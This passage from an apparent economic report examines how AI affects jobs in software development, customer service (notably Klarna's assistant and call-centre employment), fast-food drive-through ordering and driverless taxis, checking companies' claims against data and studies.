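Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, ε. Suppose each developer produces A times as much software and its price falls in proportion, to 1/A of the old price. The quantity sold then rises by a factor of A^ε, and the number of developers changes by a factor of A^(ε − 1). Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the example with 7% more developers, ε is about 1.2.

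| Output per developer | Weak demand response (ε = 0.5) | Strong demand response (ε = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | −5% | +2% |
| 1.4 times | −15% | +7% |
| 2.6 times | −38% | +21% |
| 10 times | −68% | +58% |

The first and third rows are the two ends of Narayanan and Kapoor's range. The last row shows what happens if AI also takes over much of the deciding and delivering, so that a developer needs only a tenth of the time to produce the same software. The bigger the productivity gain, the more the number of jobs depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. The table leaves out the cost of AI, which keeps prices from falling as far as labour costs do and so limits the increase in sales.

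Bessen's figures suggest that demand for software has so far responded strongly. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output, adjusted for prices, has grown by about 9.3% a year. At that rate, employers would need about 3% more developers every year even with the faster productivity growth. As Bessen says, three years is a short period. The price of software is also hard to measure when the product keeps changing.

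Software sales may also have grown for reasons other than lower prices, such as the spread of smartphones and online services. If so, the growth doesn't prove that buyers will respond as strongly when AI cuts the cost. Demand for software could also level off, as demand for cloth did once people had enough clothes, though it is hard to see a limit yet because companies can keep finding processes to automate.

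### The case that developers should still worry

Bessen's argument and the one in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers* both depend on people being needed to decide what to build and to check the result. Agents now do some of both. Claude Fable 5.2 chose a product and drew up a business plan for Ethan Mollick's newsletter, and coding agents routinely write and run their own tests. They are still unreliable at this, and maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed their tests. But time horizons have grown so fast that it would be rash to assume AI will remain unable to decide and check reliably, and Amodei expects it to take over these tasks too.

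Legal or commercial responsibility is harder to automate, because a customer or a court will want a person to answer for a failure. This guarantees work for some developers, but not for as many as today. If one engineer can check and take responsibility for what five used to produce, the company needs only a fifth as many engineers, unless it wants more software.

The evidence is also slow to arrive. Raymond and Dillon's data end before business versions of the main agents came out, Crane and Soto's run to January 2026, and the Stanford payroll data run to June. METR's longest measured horizons date from November. The most recent evidence, a recovery in job adverts, points the other way, but adverts were recovering from a very low level and don't show whom companies are hiring.

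Junior developers face the clearest risk, but hiring fewer of them could later cause problems for everyone else. Senior developers learn their work as juniors, so a company that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced people to promote. Suppose an industry has 100 senior developers, 5% of them leave each year, and five juniors replace them. Raymond and Dillon estimate that junior hiring of software engineers fell by 40% at the firms that the reviews prompted to adopt Copilot. If junior hiring fell that much across the industry, only three juniors a year would become senior developers once the smaller groups reached that level. The industry would have about 91 senior developers five years later and about 84 after ten. The fall would be smaller if the missing juniors learned their trade at other companies, or in the technical roles with less coding where Raymond and Dillon found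 no clear fall in hiring.

A single company has little reason to prevent a shortage of experienced engineers. Training juniors is expensive, and they can leave for a competitor once they become useful, so each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere. If agents can do senior work by the early 2030s, the shortage won't matter to employers, but the lack of junior hiring will still have hurt people who never got a first job. If agents can't, companies will have to pay more for experienced engineers and resume hiring beginners, who will need several years to catch up.

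## Customer service and call centres

Customer service looks easier to automate than software development. Many questions are short and repetitive, the answers are often in the company's own records, and a company that outsources its support can cut back without dismissing its own staff. The best-known claim that AI had already automated this work came from Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company.

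### Klarna's 700 agents

On 27 February 2024 Klarna announced in a press release that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. OpenAI, whose models run the assistant, reports in its customer story *Klarna* that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations and did as much work as 700 full-time agents. It also reports that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

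Klarna bought customer service from outsourcing companies and employed none of these agents itself. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the company used to need 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million was the drop in what Klarna expected to pay these companies that year. If his numbers are right, AI replaced workers in the strict sense, though the evidence is one company's own account.

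### Checking the figures

Dividing 2.3 million chats among 700 agents gives each about 3,300 a month, or 156 per working day. At 11 minutes each, those 156 chats add up to almost 29 hours. Agents usually handle several chats at once, so part of the 11 minutes is the customer waiting, but an agent would still have to keep nearly four chats going throughout a 7.5-hour shift with no breaks.

A likelier explanation is that the assistant took the quick questions. It replaced only 700 of 3,000 agents, or 23%, while handling two-thirds of the chats. If that two-thirds was 2.3 million chats, people answered the other 1.15 million, or about 500 a month for each of the remaining 2,300 agents. On these figures, a chat that stayed with a person took six or seven times as much work as one that went to the AI. The true ratio is probably lower, because some agents may also have answered phone calls and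 emails.

This makes Klarna's other comparisons less impressive. An assistant that mostly tells people whether their payment has gone through should finish faster than agents who handle disputed refunds, and should please customers at least as much. To compare the two fairly, Klarna would have to assign similar questions at random to the assistant or to human agents.

It is also unclear what counts as handling a chat. When Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024, it recited Klarna's documentation and quickly passed him on to a person. He called it "a filter to get to customer support", according to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, though he praised it for not making things up. If the 2.3 million includes chats like his, human agents still had to deal with some of them. The count also does not separate customers who gave up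 from those who got an answer, although the fall in repeat enquiries suggests that few gave up.

Klarna's later figures count "errands" instead of conversations. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people (Kantrowitz, *Klarna CEO*, 2025). That is about 1,600 per agent, half the 2024 rate. The rate may be lower because an errand can take several conversations, or because the assistant was doing harder work, such as telling customers why Klarna had turned them down. By November the equivalent had risen to 853 agents, according to the customer service trade publication CX Dive (2025). In Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025), Siemiatkowski puts the savings at $60 million. The agent figures are Klarna's own conversions from chats, not counts of people who stopped working.

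### The return of human agents

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost when organising its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Many news reports described this as the failure of the AI project.

The change was smaller than the headlines suggested. Ivanova reports that Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time. They were part of a pilot that let people in Sweden work from anywhere and choose their own schedules, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the assistant was getting more work and still covered two-thirds of chats. He also admitted to a habit of "saying everything's gonna happen in three months, when it probably will take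 three years".

Klarna ran the pilot partly to replace the thousands of agents it still used through outsourcing companies, according to CX Dive. The new agents were therefore competing more with outsourced workers than with the AI. Klarna had never employed the agents it stopped using and was not bringing them back, so "rehiring" is the wrong word, though IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) includes Klarna among companies doing it.

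By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting agents from among its own customers. Siemiatkowski compared the arrangement to driving for Uber and said satisfaction with these agents was "through the roof", according to CX Dive, but gave no figures. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that a growing number of these casual workers now take the more complex cases, while the AI handles most of the basic ones. Such workers can choose their hours but usually lack paid leave, health insurance and sometimes even a minimum wage. This change would not show up in a count of jobs, because a full-time agent at an outsourcing company and a student who logs in for an evening can both count as one worker.

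Siemiatkowski says that the agents Klarna no longer needed in 2024 moved to other clients of the outsourcing companies and that nobody lost their job. That is plausible, since such companies serve many clients and a lot of their staff leave every year. But Klarna did not employ these agents, and an agent who moves to another client fills a job that might have gone to a new recruit. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* confirms that the company still outsources customer service and describes yearly site visits and anonymous surveys of the agents, but does not give their number.

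### What Klarna spends on service

Klarna's accounts are a useful check because they don't depend on converting chats into an equivalent number of workers. The company spent $155 million on "customer service and operations" in the first nine months of 2025, up from $148 million a year earlier, according to its *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements*. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $58 million, up 14% from $51 million, according to its *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

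Whether this counts as a saving depends on the comparison. In that second quarter, revenue grew by 27% and the value of payments by 18%, according to Klarna (2026), so service costs fell from 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. But the number of active customers was only 7% higher in the third quarter than a year before (Klarna, 2026), so the cost per customer seems to have risen. The accounts are consistent with the $60 million saving, which is relative to what Klarna thinks it would otherwise have spent, but they show that service costs have not fallen since 2024. These costs also include operations other than customer service, and exchange rates affect them.

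The fall in Klarna's own headcount, which the company often mentions, is not evidence about call-centre jobs, because its employees are engineers, marketers and other office staff. Siemiatkowski expects their number to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, the number would fall below 2,000 in two years if Klarna replaced nobody.

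### Reversals and cuts that lasted

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant and let the workers keep them. A bot can answer 2,000 calls a week while the number reaching staff still rises, and the bank evidently had not checked carefully enough whether this was happening.

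Salesforce, which sells business software, made a much larger cut. Chief executive Marc Benioff said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because of AI, and explained, "I need less heads". Salesforce said that it had moved hundreds of those people into sales and other departments, and that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* still cited the cut in August 2026 and mentioned no reversal, but that is only weak evidence that all 4,000 jobs stayed gone. Salesforce also sells AI agents for customer service, so the cut helped to advertise its own products.

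Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, used a chatbot to handle about 47% of customer enquiries and retrained many of its 8,500 support staff as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Ingka could move them into its growing design business, which had €1.3 billion in revenue in 2024, but an outsourcing company that only answers calls has no other business to move its staff into.

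The same article cites a CNBC report that about half of the companies that replaced workers with AI later had to rehire some. The figure covers all kinds of work, and it could include a company that cut 700 people and rehired 20.

### An assistant for human agents

AI can also help human agents answer customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) examines this using about 3 million chats by some 5,200 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who provided support for a large company's business software. The AI tool read each chat as it happened, suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. The agent could use a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

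The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with similar agents who were still waiting. The tool raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by about 30%. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

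Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond think the tool passed on what the best agents already did, because its developers had trained it on chats that ended well. This fits the small gains among the best agents, who were partly getting their own advice back. It also raises the question of whether those agents should be paid for the knowledge they supplied, since they gained little from the tool.

The study provides strong evidence on productivity at one company, using a model much weaker than today's, but it does not measure employment. If agents resolve 15% more issues per hour, the company could handle the same number of chats with 13% fewer agents (1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.87). Whether it would cut jobs depends on demand, as with software. The tool also improved agents' written English, which makes it easier for an American company to move support to Manila. The tool could therefore add jobs in the Philippines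 and remove them in the United States.

A tool that suggests replies makes new recruits useful within weeks. But when an assistant answers the easy questions by itself, recruits lose the questions they would learn on, and the difficult cases that remain need experienced staff.

### Growth in the Philippines, decline worldwide

Employment figures for call centres seem to conflict. Punongbayan's *AI was supposed to kill this industry* reports that the Philippines, the largest location for outsourced call centres, had about 1.9 million business outsourcing workers in 2025. Of these, 1.68 million worked in contact centres and related services, 60,000 more than a year earlier. But *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the employment-data company Revelio Labs, finds that call-centre headcount worldwide has fallen 5.3% from its peak.

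| | Philippine industry association | Revelio Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Philippines | World |
| Period | 2025 | December 2023 to about mid-2026 |
| Who counts | Staff in contact centres and related outsourcing | Call-centre workers |
| Change | +60,000 (about 3.7%) | −5.3% |

The growth in the Philippines and the worldwide decline can both be right. Suppose the Philippines had 15% of the world's call-centre jobs in December 2023 and its total grew by 3.7% a year. Jobs everywhere else would then have to fall by about 8% over two and a half years to produce the worldwide decline. Any other plausible share gives a similar result. The Philippine figure also stops at the end of 2025, before the latest fall in Revelio's worldwide count, which was the steepest. That count has now fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such falls since 2009.

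Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, cites call-centre job growth in the Philippines as evidence that AI creates such jobs. According to Rogelberg, Slok thinks companies buy more customer service as AI makes it cheaper. If this effect were strong enough, call-centre employment would be growing worldwide, but it is shrinking. Offshoring explains the pattern better. Filipino agents earn roughly $240 to $1,950 a month, compared with about $2,870 in the United States, and the worldwide decline began in high-income countries. Slok's figure of 2 million Philippine call-centre workers is close to the total for the whole outsourcing industry, which includes back-office work.

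But moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total, so offshoring can't explain the whole decline. AI is an obvious candidate for the rest. Revelio found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. The timing suggests AI played a part, but customers were also moving to apps and websites, and companies that had hired for the pandemic surge in online shopping no longer needed so many agents. The peak in December 2023 also came before Klarna announced its assistant, when few companies had a chatbot that could resolve many queries.

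Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, points out that Philippine hiring might have been faster without AI, just as bank teller hiring might have been without cash machines. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. He thinks the cut partly corrected an unrealistic goal, since reaching 2.5 million would have required growth of 9.6% a year. American proposals to discourage offshoring may also slow hiring there, regardless of AI.

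Call-centre workers who leave seldom do well, according to Revelio. Of those in middle-income countries who move to another job, 10.8% go into technical support, customer success or software and data roles, where typical pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. AT&T's telephone operators also tended to move to lower-paid jobs when machines took over their work.

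### What customers prefer

In a survey by HubSpot and SurveyMonkey, 82% of consumers said they preferred human support, and more than half said they disliked or hated the use of AI in customer service. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026), which reports the survey, finds little sign that this preference is bringing back the old jobs in India. Kartik Narayan, who runs the jobs site Apna, told ETV Bharat that a company with a bad chatbot may improve it or make it easier to reach a person, rather than hire.

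The survey also asked people what they liked, not what they would pay for, and few customers choose a bank or a shop for its call centre. Siemiatkowski expects AI to provide the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact to become a "VIP experience", just as factory production made handmade furniture a luxury. If he is right, customers' preferences will protect some jobs, but far fewer than 82% of them.

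AI's unreliability probably protects more jobs than customers' preference for human agents does. According to ETV Bharat, a 2026 report by Cresta, which sells AI for call centres, found that AI alone resolved only 9% of customer support conversations worldwide, while AI and people worked together on 76%. That leaves about 15% for people alone. Cresta's customers are not a random sample of companies, but 9% is far below the two-thirds that Klarna reported. Much of the difference may arise because Klarna counted conversations that AI started, while Cresta counted those that AI finished alone.

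Employers in India are still hiring, but for different work. On the jobs site Apna, adverts for domestic call-centre jobs grew by 12% in the six months to September 2026 compared with a year earlier, while adverts for traditional phone work grew by 6%. Demand for Indian regional languages rose by 81%, and demand for English fell by 32%.

### "Totally gone"

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that AI would leave some kinds of work "totally gone", such as customer support. He described calling an AI that understands the problem and fixes it at once, without mistakes, menus or transfers. Altman, whose company sells the technology, did not say when the jobs would disappear.

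Taken literally, the forecast is far from true in late 2026, when the Philippines alone has well over a million call-centre workers. Klarna had OpenAI's help and a strong incentive to promote its assistant, but it needed more than 2,000 agents after the launch and still outsources. If AI alone finishes only about a tenth of conversations, Altman's description of the technology was also premature.

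He was right about the direction, though. Worldwide employment is falling after more than a decade of growth, and some large companies have made cuts and apparently kept them. Employment fell 5.3% in about two and a half years, or roughly 2.2% a year. At that pace it would take more than 30 years to halve the number of jobs, but the decline has been speeding up, and it could speed up further if AI just gets better at finishing the conversations it already starts. According to Revelio, the outsourcing company TaskUs expects AI agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. If prices fell by that much and companies bought no more support than before, a similar share of jobs could disappear within a few years. That would be a severe loss, but it would not eliminate the occupation.

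## Taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs

McDonald's abandoned its first AI order taker in 2024, and large chains still disagree about whether to use one, even though taking a drive-through order looks simpler than answering a customer service call. The customer chooses from a menu, the worker has no account to look up, and the conversation lasts a minute or so.

### From the IBM test to Archy

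McDonald's developed its first AI ordering system with IBM and tested it in more than 100 US restaurants. It ended the test in 2024, after videos of botched orders spread online, according to *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026). Other chains kept using AI. Wendy's introduced FreshAI, which runs on a Google language model, in 2023, and 36 of its restaurants in Ohio and Florida were using it by October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Taco Bell had AI in more than 100 restaurants by the summer of 2024, and its parent company, Yum Brands, wanted to add it to hundreds more by the end of the year, according to *Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024).

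In August 2025 a customer tried to order 18,000 cups of water from Taco Bell's AI, and the incident went viral. Staff were still listening to nearly every order so that they could take over when the AI made a mistake, according to McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025). Taco Bell still expanded the system to more than 900 restaurants by November 2026 and planned to pass 1,500 by the end of the year, according to Small's *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (2026).

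McDonald's tried again in 2026 with Archy, which takes orders in English and Spanish. Archy is part of ArchIQ, a larger system that also tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window. The US roll-out starts in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

Burger King has tested AI ordering for several years but has it in only 50 to 70 restaurants. Chakri Somisetti, who runs its restaurant technology, told a conference that some customers drive off because they "don't want to talk to a bot", according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. The chain is now building a way for customers to order from a person instead. It also uses AI to coach workers through their headsets, with the workers still taking the orders.

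Chick-fil-A has ruled out using AI to take drive-through orders. Its chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC that "we really want that hospitality to be human to human", according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Chick-fil-A takes a stand against fast-food drive-thru AI trend*. The chain does automate other work. At a restaurant it opened in Georgia in 2024, a conveyor brings a meal to the staff every six seconds. Since Cathy's reason is a preference for human contact, better AI would not necessarily change his mind, but a fall in sales might.

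Only 6% of restaurants were using AI for customer orders, according to a February 2026 National Restaurant Association report described by the trade publication Restaurant Dive.

### Why a short menu is still hard

Even a short menu allows many possible orders. If a customer can keep or leave out each of ten ingredients in a burger, there are 2^10, or 1,024, versions of it, not counting extras such as more sauce. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) found that special requests caused 62% of the wrong orders at restaurants with AI. Each year, Intouch pays people to pose as customers at large US chains. When staff took over from the AI, it was usually because the AI could not handle a special request, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out.

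The microphone also stands outdoors, next to a running engine and often a busy road. Customers have many accents. Passengers call out their own orders over the driver's, and the system has to work out which of them count. When a driver has a change of mind and says "actually, make that two", the system has to identify what "that" refers to and change the order instead of adding to it. One mystery shopper asked for chili in place of the fries in a combo meal and ended up paying for both.

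Alex Susskind, who studies restaurant technology at Cornell University, told Sataua that he had similar trouble ordering by phone. He asked a pizzeria's AI for one pizza, half pepperoni and half plain, and it kept treating the order as two pizzas. He had no easy way to reach a person and eventually went to the restaurant.

A person who hears an order for 18,000 cups of water knows it is a joke. A limit on quantities would catch that prank, but developers have to think of each limit in advance, and customers can try other pranks.

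Small errors add up here too. If each item is right 97% of the time, a four-item order is right only about 89% of the time. Human workers do no better. Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026) found that 89.3% of orders across 13 chains were right.

### What mystery shoppers found

Intouch's shoppers made 165 ordinary visits to each of the 13 chains in June and July 2026. Using the same questionnaire, they also made 120 visits, 40 per chain, to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants reported to be using AI. Intouch had also made 120 AI visits at three chains the year before.

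| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders right, restaurants with AI | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Orders right, all 13 chains | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| Shoppers satisfied, restaurants with AI | 97% | 94.2% |
| Shoppers satisfied, all 13 chains | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Had to repeat part of the order to AI | 34% | nearly 30% |

Restaurants with AI have caught up on accuracy. Their lead in 2026 is too small to mean much, because with 120 visits the true figure could be between about 84% and 95%. Their 90.8% score matches 109 of the 120 visits, so it appears to include 28 in which the AI took none of the order. The score also depends on what the customer receives, so a cook's mistake lowers it as much as one by the AI.

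AI does not seem to save customers time. Visits to the restaurants with AI took 5 minutes 14 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same three chains in the main study. In 2025 Intouch found that service was 22 seconds faster at restaurants with AI, but it compared them with the average of all 13 chains, including slow ones such as Chick-fil-A. Wendy's also reported that service was 22 seconds faster in its first test than at other restaurants in the region, but the company made that comparison itself and chose the restaurant.

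AI has lost most of its lead in customer satisfaction. Intouch suspected in 2025 that novelty was part of the appeal, and the 2026 figures fit that. These figures probably still overstate satisfaction with AI, because Intouch pays its shoppers to place orders, so they will not drive off as some Burger King customers do. In a survey by the research firm Technomic, 46% of consumers found AI ordering at a drive-through off-putting and 23% found it appealing. People have a similar preference in telephone support.

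The most important figure for jobs is how often an employee has to step in, and the published numbers conflict. PYMNTS, citing QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report, reports that AI completed 40% of the orders it handled at the three chains without an employee, twice the previous year's share. Intouch's count is much higher. AI took at least part of the order on 92 of 120 visits and completed 77 of those orders (84%) without an employee. The 2025 share was 72%, so Intouch's figures don't show a doubling either. The 40% may rest on a stricter definition, since the outline of the full study in Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) distinguishes "automation" from "true AI ordering". Intouch's count is first-hand and easier to interpret, but with only 92 orders, the true share could be from 75% to 90%.

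The rate also varies widely between chains. In a separate 2025 test, employees had to step in on 3% of orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. The article is favourable to Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles' system, but Intouch's shoppers placed the test orders. The menu may explain part of the gap, because people ask for fewer changes to a box of chicken than to a burger.

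The chains' own figures are harder to use. The AI at Checkers & Rally's has taken more than 11 million orders in 2026, according to PYMNTS, with crew members stepping in only when a customer needs one, but the total doesn't show how often that happens. McDonald's says Archy is right more than 90% of the time, which would make it about as accurate as people if McDonald's counts mistakes the way Intouch does.

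### A staffing example

Suppose a small restaurant serves 30 cars an hour and has one order taker per shift. For each car, this worker spends 45 seconds on the order, 20 seconds on payment and 35 seconds on packing and handing over the food. That makes 100 seconds per car, or 50 minutes of work an hour.

AI can save only the 45 seconds. If a share r of orders still needs a person, and the person then has to take the whole order, the work left each hour is

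27.5 + 22.5 × r minutes

The worker spends the 27.5 minutes on payment and packing, which the AI does not do. If the AI completes 40% of orders alone, r is 0.6 and the worker still has 41 minutes of work an hour. The nine minutes saved are spread over twelve gaps of 45 seconds, which are too short for the owner to send anyone home.

A busier restaurant may have someone on a headset who only takes orders. At 60 cars an hour, that person spends 45 minutes of each hour taking orders.

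| Orders that need a person | Small restaurant: work left for the one worker | Busy restaurant: work left for the order taker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no AI) | 50 minutes an hour | 45 minutes an hour |
| 60% (QSR Magazine's figure) | 41 | 27 |
| 16% (Intouch's count) | 31 | 7 |
| 3% (Bojangles) | 28 | 1 |

The owner can cut either post only if other staff have time for the work that remains. If the cooks in the small restaurant have 30 spare minutes an hour between them, the owner can cut the post there once no more than about 11% of orders need a person. If they have only 25, the owner cannot cut it even if the AI handles every order without help. In the busy restaurant, a cashier with ten spare minutes an hour could cover for the order taker once the share of orders that need a person falls to about 22%. The chains' share is already below that by Intouch's count, but far above it by QSR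 Magazine's figure.

The real threshold is lower, because a customer waiting at the speaker needs help immediately. If 16% of orders needed help, the cashier would have to stop what they were doing about ten times an hour, and might be serving another customer at the window. If somebody has to listen to every order, as at Taco Bell in 2025, that person can work with their hands while the AI takes orders but still has to pay attention to each one.

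A chain may want AI even if it saves no labour, because the AI offers extra items more reliably than a busy worker does. Mystery shoppers got such an offer on 79.2% of visits to restaurants with AI, about 20 percentage points more than at the same chains in the main study. Yum reports that Taco Bells with AI sell about 1.5% more because customers spend more per order. The small restaurant takes $300 an hour at $10 a car, so a 1.5% increase would bring in $4.50 an hour before the cost of the extra food. The nine minutes of labour are worth $2.25 at $15 an hour, and only if the owner can use them.

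### Staffing and turnover so far

Taco Bell's owner, Yum, says that AI makes workers stay in their jobs longer. Its chief legal officer, Erika Burkhardt, says the system makes the job easier, and Omilia, which supplies it, reports early signs of lower turnover, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). This is plausible, since taking orders over a headset is one of the hardest parts of a dinner rush. But both companies have an interest in the claim, and it is weak evidence without numbers or a comparison with similar restaurants. Entrepreneur's *Taco Bell Is Replacing Drive-Thru Workers With AI* reports, despite its title, that workers at these restaurants now spend more time on food and customers.

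A restaurant can cut staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing workers who quit. In August 2026, 3.5% of workers in US hotels, restaurants and bars quit, the highest rate of any industry. At that rate, a restaurant with 20 employees loses one about every six weeks. If turnover does fall, restaurants will advertise fewer openings even if the number of jobs stays the same.

McDonald's says that Archy does the equivalent of 50 hours of work but has not said what this means for staffing, according to Chowhound's *The 14 Biggest Fast Food Changes Of 2026* (2026). The article does not give the period. Fifty hours a week in each restaurant would be a little more than one full-time job, while 50 hours a month would be less than a third of one.

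National employment figures cannot yet show whether AI drive-throughs have added or cut jobs. If 5,000 US restaurants used AI at the drive-through and each had cut one full-time post, the industry would have lost 5,000 jobs out of several million. That loss would be too small to distinguish from the effects of changes in wages or in how often people eat out. McDonald's could have a larger effect because it has about 13,500 US restaurants. If each saved 50 staff hours a week and McDonald's cut jobs instead of using the hours for other work, about 17,000 full-time jobs would go, which is still well under 1% of fast-food employment.

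## Driverless taxis and trucks

A driving system has to be far more reliable than a drive-through ordering system before its maker can remove the driver, because a car that misjudges a crossing can kill someone, while a misheard order costs the restaurant a few dollars. Cars first completed a long course without drivers in 2005, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020. These services have grown quickly since, although Waymo, the largest in the United States, still drives less than 0.01% of the miles that Americans do.

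### From the desert to the street

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA held the contest at a disused air base, where the cars had to drive about 60 miles among other moving vehicles while obeying traffic rules. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Google started its own project in 2009 with several engineers from the contests, and later renamed it Waymo.

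The forecasts came about ten years after the desert race:

- In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021". Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing the system, in October 2022.
- In September 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that driverless fleets would account for "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021, the year his deadline ran out.
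- In April 2019 Elon Musk said of Tesla that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Tesla had none in 2020. It started a small service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

Two accidents badly damaged the industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver was not watching the road. Uber gave its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020 in return for a stake in the company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

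### What the levels mean

Engineers describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which the standards body SAE International maintains. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by a research institute that US car insurers fund, explains the higher levels:

| Level | Who drives | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
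| 2 | The car steers and controls speed, but a person must watch at all times | Widely on sale |
| 3 | The car drives in specified conditions, but a person must take over when asked | Very rare |
| 4 | The car does all the driving, with nobody supervising, under certain conditions | Waymo and a few rivals |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere, in all conditions | Does not exist |

Going from Level 2 to Level 4 removes the driver and the driver's wage. Level 5 only removes the remaining limits on where and when the car can work. LeCun's complaint that no car learns to drive anywhere in 20 hours, as a teenager does, is about Level 5, but a taxi company needs only Level 4 in the city where its customers are.

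Waymo prepares its cars separately for each city. It first maps the streets and tests the cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes plans for this stage in Germany. The cars then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and later paying customers. In Houston, Waymo took riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. It tests freeways separately. A human driver who moves from Houston to Dallas needs a few days to learn the roads. Waymo needs months, but after that every car it sends there can drive on them.

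### Waymo and its rivals

Waymo has about 4,000 cars and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). That is about 18 rides per car per day. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of the cars are in the San Francisco area and more than 900 are in Los Angeles, together about half the fleet (cited in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a driver in early 2023. By late October 2026 the total had passed 300 million, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026).

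Waymo is adding cities faster than rides. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company operated in six metropolitan areas in February, with more than 400,000 rides a week, and in 15 cities by October. Rides had more than tripled over 2025, to 15 million. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had aimed for a million a week by the end of 2026, which looks out of reach. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that weekly rides in California in September were only about 8% above April's peak.

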